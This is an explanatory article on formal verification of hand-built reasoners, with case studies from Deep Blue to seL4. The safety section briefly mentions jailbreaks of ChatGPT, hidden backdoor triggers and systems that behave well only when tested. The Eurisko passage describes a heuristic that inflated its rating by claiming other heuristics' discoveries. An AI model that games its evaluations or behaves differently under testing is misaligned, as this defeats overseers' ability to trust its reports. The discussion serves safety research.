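# Formal verification of hand-built reasoning systems: can they reach superhuman capability, and what does provability cost?

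## What is a hand-built reasoner, and what could be proved about it?

A hand-built reasoner is a computer program that draws conclusions using rules, data structures and search methods that people wrote explicitly. Examples include expert systems, which apply long lists of if-then rules, and automated theorem provers. Researchers also call this tradition symbolic AI or "good old-fashioned AI", a name the philosopher John Haugeland coined in 1985. In a learned system, by contrast, engineers choose an architecture, usually a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and working out those rules from the weights is a separate research field.

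A rule that a person wrote has a stated meaning, so a mathematician can work out what follows from it. A trained network is equally precise, but its weights offer very little that a proof can use. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, on every permitted input. Engineers already do this for some conventional software. Researchers disagree on whether a reasoner verified this way could become more capable than people, and on how much capability it would have to give up to be verified.

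### Formal systems, checking and searching

A proof of this kind is stricter than one in a mathematics journal because a machine must be able to follow every step. It is written in a formal system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines as axioms and rules of inference, with a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A program called a proof checker can therefore determine whether any finite list of formulas is a proof.

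Proof checkers can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites the checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal mathematics. It has 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof, known as proof search, takes far more computation because a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. An alphabet of ten symbols gives ten billion strings of length ten, and ten billion times as many of length twenty.

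A reasoner is sound if it never asserts or accepts anything false, and complete if it misses nothing true within the class of questions considered. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "don't know" to every question is sound. It is harder to be sound and still answer many questions. Logicians call a formal system complete if, for every statement in its language, it can prove either the statement or its negation. A consistent system never proves both.

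### Four kinds of proof about one small program

At least four things could be proved about a program that takes a whole number and outputs "prime" if the number's only divisors are 1 and itself, and "composite" otherwise.

The most modest kind of proof shows that a single answer is correct. Suppose the program outputs "composite" for 221 and also prints 13 × 17. Anyone can multiply the factors and confirm the result without knowing how the program works or whether it is reliable. The factors are a certificate, meaning evidence supplied with an answer that lets a checker confirm the answer with little computation.

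A certificate for "prime" is harder to devise because there is no factor to display. Vaughan Pratt described one in 1975. It consists of a number *a* and the prime factors of *n* − 1, where *n* is the number to be certified. The checker raises *a* to the power *n* − 1 and divides by *n*, and the remainder must be 1. It then repeats the calculation with the power (*n* − 1)/*q* for each prime factor *q*, and none of these remainders may be 1. For *n* = 229, *a* = 6 works. The prime factors of 228 are 2, 3 and 19; 6²²⁸ leaves a remainder of 1, while 6¹¹⁴, 6⁷⁶ and 6¹² leave 228, 134 and 165.

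The checker must also confirm that the claimed prime factors are prime. Otherwise, a cheat could pass off 85, which is 5 × 17, as prime by offering *a* = 4 and claiming that 6 and 14 are the prime factors of 84. The remainders would be 1, 16 and 16, which pass the test. A Pratt certificate therefore contains smaller certificates for the factors, and so on down to primes that the checker already knows. Checking the whole certificate is quick even for long numbers, but producing it requires factoring *n* − 1, which can be very slow.

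A certificate for 229 does not support the program's answer for 233. A proof of the program covers every answer by showing that, for every *n*, the program outputs "prime" exactly when *n* is prime. For a program that tries every divisor up to the square root of *n*, the proof is short, since a composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root. More sophisticated methods take much more work to prove correct. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the AKS primality test, named after their initials. Chan (2019), in *Mechanisation of the AKS Algorithm*, proved it correct in HOL4, a program in which a person builds a formal proof and the machine checks each step. The theorem establishes both soundness, meaning that the test never calls a composite number prime, and completeness, meaning that it never misses a prime. Testing could not establish either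 property, because there are infinitely many numbers to test.

A correct program is not necessarily useful. The divisor-by-divisor program is correct, but it may need about 10⁵⁰ divisions to test a prime of 100 digits. At a trillion divisions a second, that would take 10³⁸ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Showing that a program is useful requires a proof of competence, which establishes that the program will succeed on a stated range of problems, here within a stated time. Chan also proved a theorem of this kind, that the number of steps AKS takes grows no faster than the 21st power of the length of the number in binary digits. Theorists count any fixed power as efficient, but doubling the length multiplies this bound by about two million. The actual number of steps may be much lower, but Chan noted in *Mechanisation of AKS Algorithm* that a decade after publication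 the test still had little practical use because of the high power in its time estimate.

Programmers who need large primes for encryption often use the Miller–Rabin test instead, which is faster but relies on random choices. A "composite" result is always correct, but a "prime" result has a small chance of error, which further rounds of the test can make negligible. Mathematicians have proved bounds on that error, so users still have a proven guarantee, though a weaker one than certainty that the number is prime.

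Competence is also harder to define for a general reasoner than for a primality test. A primality test can be required to work for all numbers of up to 1,000 digits, but nobody has a comparable formal description of the problems that a good scientist or engineer can solve.

The fourth kind of proof is about a program's successor. Suppose a programmer rewrites the primality test to make it faster. The old theorem covers only the old code, so the programmer can either prove the new version correct from scratch or prove that it gives the same output as the old one on every input. Either way, the specification stays the same and the proof is constructed outside the program.

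A reasoner can face a further obstacle when it rewrites itself and must first prove, in its own formal system, that the new version will keep some property. If the property is "accepts only true statements" and the new version relies on the same axioms, the reasoner has to use those axioms to prove that they are reliable. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to the second of Gödel's results below, blocks the most direct way of doing this.

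### What Gödel, Turing and Rice proved

Four mathematical results come up often in arguments about provable reasoners. Kurt Gödel published the earliest two in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. His second incompleteness theorem, which needs slightly more arithmetic, is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

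The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that unprovability is always relative to a particular system. Gödel did not find truths that no one could ever prove, though his result is often misread that way. A statement that one system cannot prove becomes trivially provable if it is added as a new axiom. The enlarged system has unprovable statements of its own, and so does every further extension whose axioms a machine can still recognise. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, so this incompleteness does not trouble most working mathematicians.

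The incompleteness theorems do not apply to some useful systems. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, as is the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. In each theory, a mechanical procedure can decide whether any statement is true or false.

The other two results are about programs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the halting problem has no general solution, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in a 1951 dissertation to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how its code is written. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such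 a property. Both results assume an idealised computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states to examine.

"Correctly identifies primes" is a property of this kind, so by Rice's theorem no program can always determine whether arbitrary code is a correct primality test. Yet Chan proved that one particular primality test is correct. This is possible because Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but still allows proofs about programs designed to be provable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A designer can start with a finite set of components proved to have a property, combine them only by operations that preserve it, and so generate an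 infinite family of systems that all have the property. They conclude that developers should build guarantees into the architecture rather than try to establish them afterwards for whatever model training has produced.

### Why proof appeals to safety researchers, and what they dispute

Much of the recent interest in provable reasoners comes from people who worry that advanced AI could do serious harm and doubt that testing can rule this out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, users found ways around the precautions in OpenAI's ChatGPT within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Testing could also miss a trigger for bad behaviour that an attacker has planted and made cryptographically hard to detect. A system might also recognise the test environment and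 behave well only there.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers supply a world model, which formally describes the environment and is used to derive the effects of actions; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee connecting the two. They draw a parallel with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but it is weaker support for formal proof, since bridge engineers achieved the lower rate with calculations and safety margins, not machine-checked theorems.

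Proof is also attractive when a system may be smarter than the people overseeing it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so a simple checker could vet work from an untrusted learned system. They expect the powerful programs that people eventually deploy to be mostly conventional code, because language models' inner workings look "far too messy" to verify easily.

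Researchers disagree about whether such programs could be as capable as unverified ones, and some expect the demand for proof to limit capability. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that if a system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, those people can easily and provably solve some problems that the system cannot. Under the paper's definition, a human-level system must have some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution, so a single exception disqualifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan state that looser definitions might allow a system to be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

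Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a more sweeping claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*: no system can be both fully general and certifiable as safe on a lasting basis, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system may be verifiable at a given moment. A separate, practical worry is that developers who must prove everything will work more slowly and have to leave out methods that succeed for reasons nobody can state.

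Other researchers expect proof and capability to grow together. Tegmark and Omohundro think the advantage of neural networks lies in learning, because training can improve a network in small steps, whereas searching directly through all possible programs is hopeless. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, verified conventional code could run it with no loss of performance, and AI would do the laborious work of writing the code and the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also think systems with guarantees could plausibly stay competitive with systems that lack them.

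Much depends on whether anyone can extract what a network has learned and restate it as readable code. Tegmark and Omohundro put their hopes in rapid progress on tools for examining networks from outside. They concede that a system might need human-level general intelligence to explain its own knowledge this way, in which case the method could arrive too late.

The two camps are often discussing different kinds of proof. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem concerns a whole program that must be right whenever it answers, and Gumbau Mezquita's main objection concerns successor systems. Neither rules out a certificate for a single answer, which a checker can confirm whatever kind of system produced it.

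## Where have hand-built systems surpassed people, and where did they stall?

Hand-built programs have beaten the best people at chess, checkers and one form of poker, and they solve olympiad geometry problems at the level of gold medallists. Some of these results were proved, while the only evidence for others is the games the programs won. Researchers also spent decades writing rules for medicine and everyday common sense, but those systems never got beyond narrow uses.

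### Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, credited a custom chip for searching chess positions, heavy use of parallel hardware, extra search along selected lines, a database of grandmaster games and a complex evaluation function, which scores each position to estimate who is winning. According to their slides for the Hot Chips conference, the designers aimed to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip. The finished machine had 30 processor nodes with 16 chips each and examined an average of 200 million positions a second.

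The program tried each legal move, then each reply, and so on to a chosen depth, and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. A technique called alpha-beta search let it skip many lines. For example, if it had already found a move that kept the game level, and then found that the opponent could answer another move by winning a rook, it could drop that second move without examining the opponent's other answers. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching eight half-moves ahead without skipping means scoring about 2.25 trillion positions, which would take three hours at Deep Blue's speed. With the best possible skipping, the number falls to its square root, about 1.5 million, which takes less than a hundredth of a second.

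Mathematicians have proved that alpha-beta search returns the same score as a search that skips nothing. The theorem does not show that the scores are any good, and Deep Blue's scores came from human judgement and tuning. Deep Blue therefore had no proof that it played well or that its program was correct. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, later said that a bug had made it play a random move in the first game against Kasparov.

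### Checkers

Chinook, a checkers program developed at the University of Alberta from 1989, was also at first a strong player with no guarantee of perfect play. In 1992 it narrowly lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, who had lost three games in four decades, and illness forced Tinsley to abandon the 1994 rematch. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports that Chinook was much stronger than any human by 1996. The team took another eleven years to prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

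"Checkers Is Solved" presents a weak solution of the game, which gives the result of perfect play and a strategy that secures it from the starting position. A strong solution would give the right result for each of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

The proof combined a database of endgame results with a search from the opening. A program computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, using the results for smaller positions to work out the results for larger ones. The database covers 39 trillion positions, less than a ten-millionth of all checkers positions. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in the database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly and many lines of play soon reach the database.

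The forward search could leave out most of the game. To show that Black can at least draw, it needs one good Black move in each position and every possible White reply. For example, White has seven replies to the checkers opening move 09-13. The search proved that one leads to a draw and that Black gets at least a draw against the other six, so 09-13 is worth exactly a draw. It then proved that none of Black's other opening moves wins. In all, the team had to solve 19 of about 300 three-move openings, and the forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions.

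Chinook was poorly suited to proving results. It could identify positions that looked drawn, but making it prove draws during an ordinary search seriously degraded its performance. The team ran Chinook on each position for about 15 seconds and, if it found no proven result, passed the position to a program designed for proving, which ran for up to 100 seconds.

The result is a proof of competence, since it shows that the strategy never loses from the starting position against any opponent. It does not necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders. Accepting the proof also requires trusting the computation. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and some of the calculations have been independently confirmed, but the programs have no machine-checked proof of correctness. The team did not store the whole proof, which would have filled many tens of terabytes. They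 kept the top ten million positions, and a program recomputes the rest of a line on request in about two minutes.

Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, so this method cannot settle it with any foreseeable computer.

### Limit hold'em poker

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so to play well they have to bluff and vary their play. In heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form with fixed bet sizes, a strategy must assign probabilities to the available actions at 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program Cepheus computed a nearly perfect strategy.

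Cepheus played against itself. At each decision point it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using. It then chose among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If the totals were 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −5 for folding, it would raise three-quarters of the time and call one-quarter of the time. The team's variant of this method recorded the −5 as zero, so folding could return to the strategy as soon as it proved useful. The computation made 1,579 passes over the game and took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

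Another program then calculated that the most damaging possible opponent could win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game from the finished strategy. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because nobody could detect so small a flaw by playing. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day for 70 years, and always chose the most damaging reply, would still have a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

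This is also a proof of competence, and it gives a numerical bound. The bound does not depend on how Cepheus found its strategy, so the team could use a strategy that the method's theory did not cover. The theory's guarantee applies to the average of the strategies from all the passes, but the researchers noticed that the latest strategy usually did better, so they used that one and measured its worst case directly.

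Their measurements of older programs show that match results are a poor guide to a program's worst case. Polaris narrowly lost to professional players in 2007, and a newer version narrowly beat them in 2008. An opponent who exploited each program's weaknesses perfectly could have won 276 thousandths of a big blind per game from the 2007 version and 235 from the 2008 version, while a professional typically hopes to win 50 from a weaker player. In 2009 the Alberta group's competition program, Hyperborean, adopted a shortcut with no theoretical guarantee. With it, Hyperborean lost slightly less to Cepheus than its 2008 version did, 19 thousandths per game instead of 22, but its worst case rose from 267 to 441.

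Cepheus is a borderline case of a hand-built system. People wrote its rules and algorithm, but its strategy is a vast table of probabilities that came out of self-play.

### Olympiad geometry

Geometry is one of four subjects at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Hand-built provers use two main methods for geometry problems, usually together. A deductive database applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one" until it finds no new facts. An algebraic module turns facts about angles and ratios into linear equations. The prover keeps the steps that led to each new fact, so when it solves a problem, it also produces a proof of the answer.

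Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, replaces the figure with coordinates. To prove that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, for example, the ends of the diameter can be placed at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third point at (*u*, *x*). The third point is on the circle if *x*² + *u*² − 1 = 0. The two sides that meet there are perpendicular if (*u* + 1)(*u* − 1) + *x*² = 0, which expands to the same equation. Dividing the conclusion's polynomial by the assumption's leaves no remainder, so the theorem holds. Harder problems have many assumptions, and the method eliminates one coordinate at a time. It also lists degenerate cases that the theorem must exclude, such as two points coinciding.

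Mathematicians have proved that Wu's method can decide broad classes of geometric statements, but not that it does so within a reasonable time. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used a laptop to run the method on 30 IMO problems. The method solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds. On the other problems that their software could express, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

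The same 30 problems are the usual test for learned rivals. The best known is AlphaGeometry (2024), in which a language model proposes extra points to add to the figure and a hand-written engine makes the deductions. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with written rules. Its program, HAGeo, calculates coordinates for the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at a point or a midpoint falling on a circle. It adds some of these points, runs the engine again, and repeats this up to 4,096 times. A numerical coincidence only suggests where to look, so the engine must still derive the conclusion. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) also uses a learned model, but trains it on 100,000 problems, compared with AlphaGeometry's 100 million.

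| System | Learned component | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive database with algebra | None | 15 |
| Wu's method | None | 15 |
| Wu's method plus deductive database with algebra | None | 21 |
| Euclid-Omni | Language model | 22 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 24 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with randomly added points | None | 25 |
| HAGeo | None | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 and TongGeometry | Neural models | 30 |

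For comparison, Sinha and colleagues give averages of 15.2 for all contestants, 22.9 for silver medallists and 25.9 for gold medallists.

Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 problems that are harder on average. HAGeo solved 287 and AlphaGeometry 177, although the researchers reduced AlphaGeometry's search to fit a 90-minute limit. HAGeo solved two of the 22 hardest problems, and AlphaGeometry solved none. The strongest systems still combine a learned component with a hand-written engine. On a larger set of 50 IMO problems, *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports 43 solved, one more than AlphaGeometry 2, and *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 44. Most of the problems that last system missed involve calculations that its symbolic engine cannot express.

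AlphaGeometry originally scored 25, but Duan and colleagues lowered this to 24 because its published proof for a 2020 problem assumes, without proving it, that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming mistake. The error was in a deduction step, which the hand-written engine performs, so individually valid rules do not guarantee a sound prover if nobody has verified the code that applies them. Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

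No purely hand-built system has a comparable record across the whole olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that in 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, and neither used a symbolic engine.

### MYCIN, Eurisko and Cyc

Expert systems were the main attempt to take hand-written reasoning beyond games and mathematics. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules. One rule gave a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis that an organism was *Bacteroides* if it was rod-shaped, anaerobic and gram-negative (a staining test result). If a second rule supported the same hypothesis with a weight of 0.5, MYCIN combined the weights as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This formula can count the same evidence twice when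 the rules overlap.

MYCIN nevertheless performed well. In a blinded evaluation of ten meningitis cases, published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of its treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, partly because a doctor had to type in the details of each case. It could list the rules behind a recommendation, so a doctor could check that the recommendation followed from them. It had none of the four kinds of proof, because no one has formally stated what makes a treatment right.

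Commercial expert systems became expensive to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which worked out the parts needed for computer orders, saved the company millions of dollars a year. But it grew from under a thousand rules to more than ten thousand, and engineers had to keep revising them as the products changed.

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed from the late 1970s, used heuristics (rules of thumb) to find new concepts and to change its other heuristics. It helped Lenat win a national space-combat game tournament in 1981 and 1982 with fleets that human players had not thought of. Lenat sifted through its ideas each night, and gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. There was no proof that a change Eurisko made would preserve anything useful. One heuristic rose to the top of its ratings by attaching its own name to other heuristics' valuable discoveries.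 Lenat later concluded that such programs do well only while small changes to their notation tend to produce meaningful ideas, and that Eurisko lacked the broad knowledge it needed to keep making progress.

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to supply that knowledge, by having people write down common sense in formal logic. In 1986 he expected the work to take about 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, common estimates were about 2,000 person-years of effort and 25 to 30 million statements. Cyc found some commercial and government users. Lenat had expected it to be learning mostly by reading for itself within about a decade, but it never reached that point. Cyc can show the chain of statements behind an answer, but many of those statements are defaults with exceptions, so a valid chain can still lead to a false conclusion. Its developers found general theorem proving too slow and wrote more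 than a thousand specialised reasoning modules to avoid it.

### Stockfish drops its hand-written evaluation

Chess later allowed an unusually clean comparison of written and learned knowledge. Stockfish, a free chess program, used to score positions with a formula that experts had written and refined over many years. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to do the same job and left the rest of the program largely alone. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 93 points on the Elo scale of playing strength.

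The gap widened as the network improved. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, puts the gap at about 250 Elo points by August 2023, when the developers deleted the old formula. With that lead, the stronger side should score about 81% of the points. The formula made up roughly a quarter of the code. In Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers called it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important to the program's strength.

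Stockfish lost no proofs when its written formula was replaced, because nobody had ever proved anything about how accurately the formula evaluated positions. Its scores did become harder to interpret, since a person could trace a score in the old formula to terms such as king safety. The developers accept or reject changes based on test games, which provide statistical evidence about a new version but no proof.

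People still write much of the chess engine Stockfish by hand. For Stockfish 18, released in 2026, the developers refined the hand-written search and gave its neural network new inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17 and is stronger than any human even on old hardware.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson" and the replies

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a general rule from histories like this one. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more computation overtake it. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, and gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, in which case adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, but the price of computation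 has fallen exponentially for decades.

Sutton's argument counts only partly against hand-built reasoners. He objects to programming in what people know about a subject, but he counts Deep Blue as a victory for search, even though its designers also gave it chess knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from checkers, where deep search made most specialist knowledge unnecessary. It is also much easier to prove theorems about a short, general search program than about thousands of rules. The difficulty for provability comes from learning, the other method Sutton favors.

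The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning shifts human effort to designing the network, labelling the data and choosing the training method. Image-recognition networks, for example, succeed partly because their designers built in the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also argued that a fair comparison must include the energy and data that learning uses, and that Moore's law was slowing. Later evidence supports part of this reply. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which designs with physical symmetries built in kept their advantage as the networks grew. However, the built-in structure that worked in these examples is compact and exact, very unlike a catalogue of common sense.

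*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) accepts Sutton's history but blames manual annotation rather than logic. Formal representations of language supported sound inference, but the systems grew only as fast as people could annotate sentences by hand. Cyc fits this diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, machine-written annotations could revive the approach, though somebody would have to establish that the annotations were true. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead argues that symbolic methods became central because limited computing power forced people to simplify the world before reasoning about it, which implies that the role of these methods shrinks as computers improve.

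HAGeo's results partly support both sides. Adding random points to a faster engine raised the score on the 30 problems from 15 to 25 through search alone, and the written heuristics added only three more. The heuristics mattered much more on the 409 harder problems, where they solved 287 with 8,192 attempts per problem, compared with 218 for random points. Raising the number of attempts from 2,048 to 8,192 gained 24 problems for the heuristics and 14 for the random method, so the gains from written knowledge had not yet levelled off as Sutton predicts.

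### What the successes have in common

The complete rules of checkers, chess and hold'em fit on a few pages, and the axioms of plane geometry are nearly as compact. Each task has a formal goal, so a program can check without human help whether it has won a game or reached the required conclusion. As a result, more computation improves the program directly. SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true, have the same advantages. Running MYCIN for longer could not establish whether an antibiotic would cure a patient, and a faster computer would not have written Cyc's statements.

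Extra computation affects strength and provability differently. Chinook outplayed everyone by searching a tiny part of checkers, but proving that it could not lose required accounting for every possible reply. Such a proof was feasible at 10¹⁴ positions but is hopeless for chess, even though an ordinary computer can outplay the world champion.

Exact rules and a formal goal are not always enough for a hand-built system to surpass people. Go has both, but programs surpassed the best human players only when they combined search with an evaluation learned through self-play. Formal mathematics also has both, but outside geometry the strongest provers use neural networks to choose which steps to try. In these fields, the number of possible moves grows so quickly that the search needs good guidance, which people have not managed to write down.

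## What does it take to verify a large program, and is the cost falling?

A loop can run any number of times, so programmers cannot prove it correct by checking every possible run. They instead look for an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this method in the late 1960s, and verification of large programs still relies on it. The lines below divide a whole number *a* by a positive whole number *b* by repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in *q* and the remainder in *r*.

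```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

The specification is that, if *a* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ 1, the program stops with *a* = *q* × *b* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *b*. A suitable invariant is that *a* = *q* × *b* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0. It creates four proof obligations, small theorems that together establish the specification:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because *a* = 0 × *b* + *a* and *a* ≥ 0.
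2. Each pass preserves it. If *a* = *q* × *b* + *r* and *r* ≥ *b*, then *a* = (*q* + 1) × *b* + (*r* − *b*), and *r* − *b* ≥ 0.
3. The loop ends only when *r* < *b*, and this together with the invariant is the required result.
4. The loop does end, because *r* falls by at least 1 on each pass and never drops below 0.

Proving these obligations takes only school algebra, but finding the invariant is harder. For example, "*r* ≥ 0" is also true throughout, but it is too weak to show that *q* is the right quotient. Tools for the programming languages Dafny and Verus extract the obligations and pass them to an automatic solver. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants like HOL4, so the user has to supply the proof.

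In an operating system, one invariant might be that no two programs own the same piece of memory. The proof must then show that every operation that touches memory preserves this invariant, and a real system has hundreds of such invariants.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel whose developers in Sydney completed its main proof in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware. A microkernel does only a few essential jobs, such as protecting memory and passing messages, and leaves files and devices to ordinary programs.

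The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The project took about 25 person-years, of which about 12 went into verifying the kernel itself. The total also includes design, new tools and models that the team later dropped. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) counts 20 person-years for the proof, which comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

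The theorem is that, for any input, the C code does only what a more abstract specification allows. Testing had found 16 defects in the code before the proof began, and the proof found another 144.

The team designed the kernel to make this possible, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The verified version ran on a single processor core and responded to interrupts only at a few chosen points, because otherwise the proof would have had to cover every order in which events could overlap. The kernel never allocated memory for itself, so programs had to supply it. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including function pointers and "goto". The original proof assumed that the compiler, the boot code, the assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly.

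Later work removed some of those assumptions. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs that the compiled code matches the C on two processor families, that information cannot flow where the security policy forbids it, and that operations finish within fixed times on one ARM processor.

Verification did not make seL4 slow. seL4's *Fact Sheet* puts it at two to ten times the speed of comparable microkernels, though this is the developers' own figure. Verification did take labour and leave seL4 without some features. Some of the labour is permanent, because the developers accept no change to verified code until the proofs, which have grown to 1.3 million lines, pass again.

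### The CompCert compiler and hardware division

CompCert, developed in France by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, translates C programs into machine code. Its central theorem is that the machine code behaves as the C source prescribes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the 2005 version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The proofs later reached 100,000 lines and six person-years of work, and were eight times as long as the compiler.

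Leroy reported in 2009 that programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower on average than programs compiled with GCC, the standard free compiler, at its second optimisation level. CompCert performed fewer optimisations because each one needed its own proof. A team can instead start with fast code and verify it. Microsoft's *Project Everest* reports that researchers verified OpenSSL's fastest assembly code for a routine that protects about 90% of secure internet connections. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library. Their own verified library took roughly three person-years to build.

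Chip makers turned to proof after users discovered in 1994 that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly because five entries were missing from a lookup table. Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips. Testing every case is impossible because there are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

A hardware divider usually produces the quotient a few binary digits at a time, and its invariant resembles the one for the loop above. The quotient so far times the divisor, plus what is left, equals the number being divided. Engineers can therefore use a divide-and-conquer proof. They show that one step preserves the invariant and keeps the remainder small enough for the next step, prove the rounding and the special cases separately, and combine the results. A divide-and-conquer proof that a double-precision divider is correct, reported in 2023, took 7.5 hours of computer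 time.

Intel went further with its Core i7, where Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had verified the unit that carries out the processor's instructions and dropped the usual testing of that unit. The work took about twenty person-years. Engineers still simulate whole processors, because automatic checking methods that work on a single unit have too many states to explore when the units are joined.

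### Where the bugs were

Several groups have since looked for errors in verified software. In one test, researchers at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

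Some of CompCert's errors came from the part that reads and simplifies the source code, which nobody had verified at the time. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The verified middle of the compiler had none of the bugs that the researchers found in rival compilers. seL4's page on its proofs quotes their conclusion from early 2011 that, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

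Results were similar for distributed systems, in which several computers keep shared data consistent even if some fail. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the system to the network and disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The team found none in the verified protocols.

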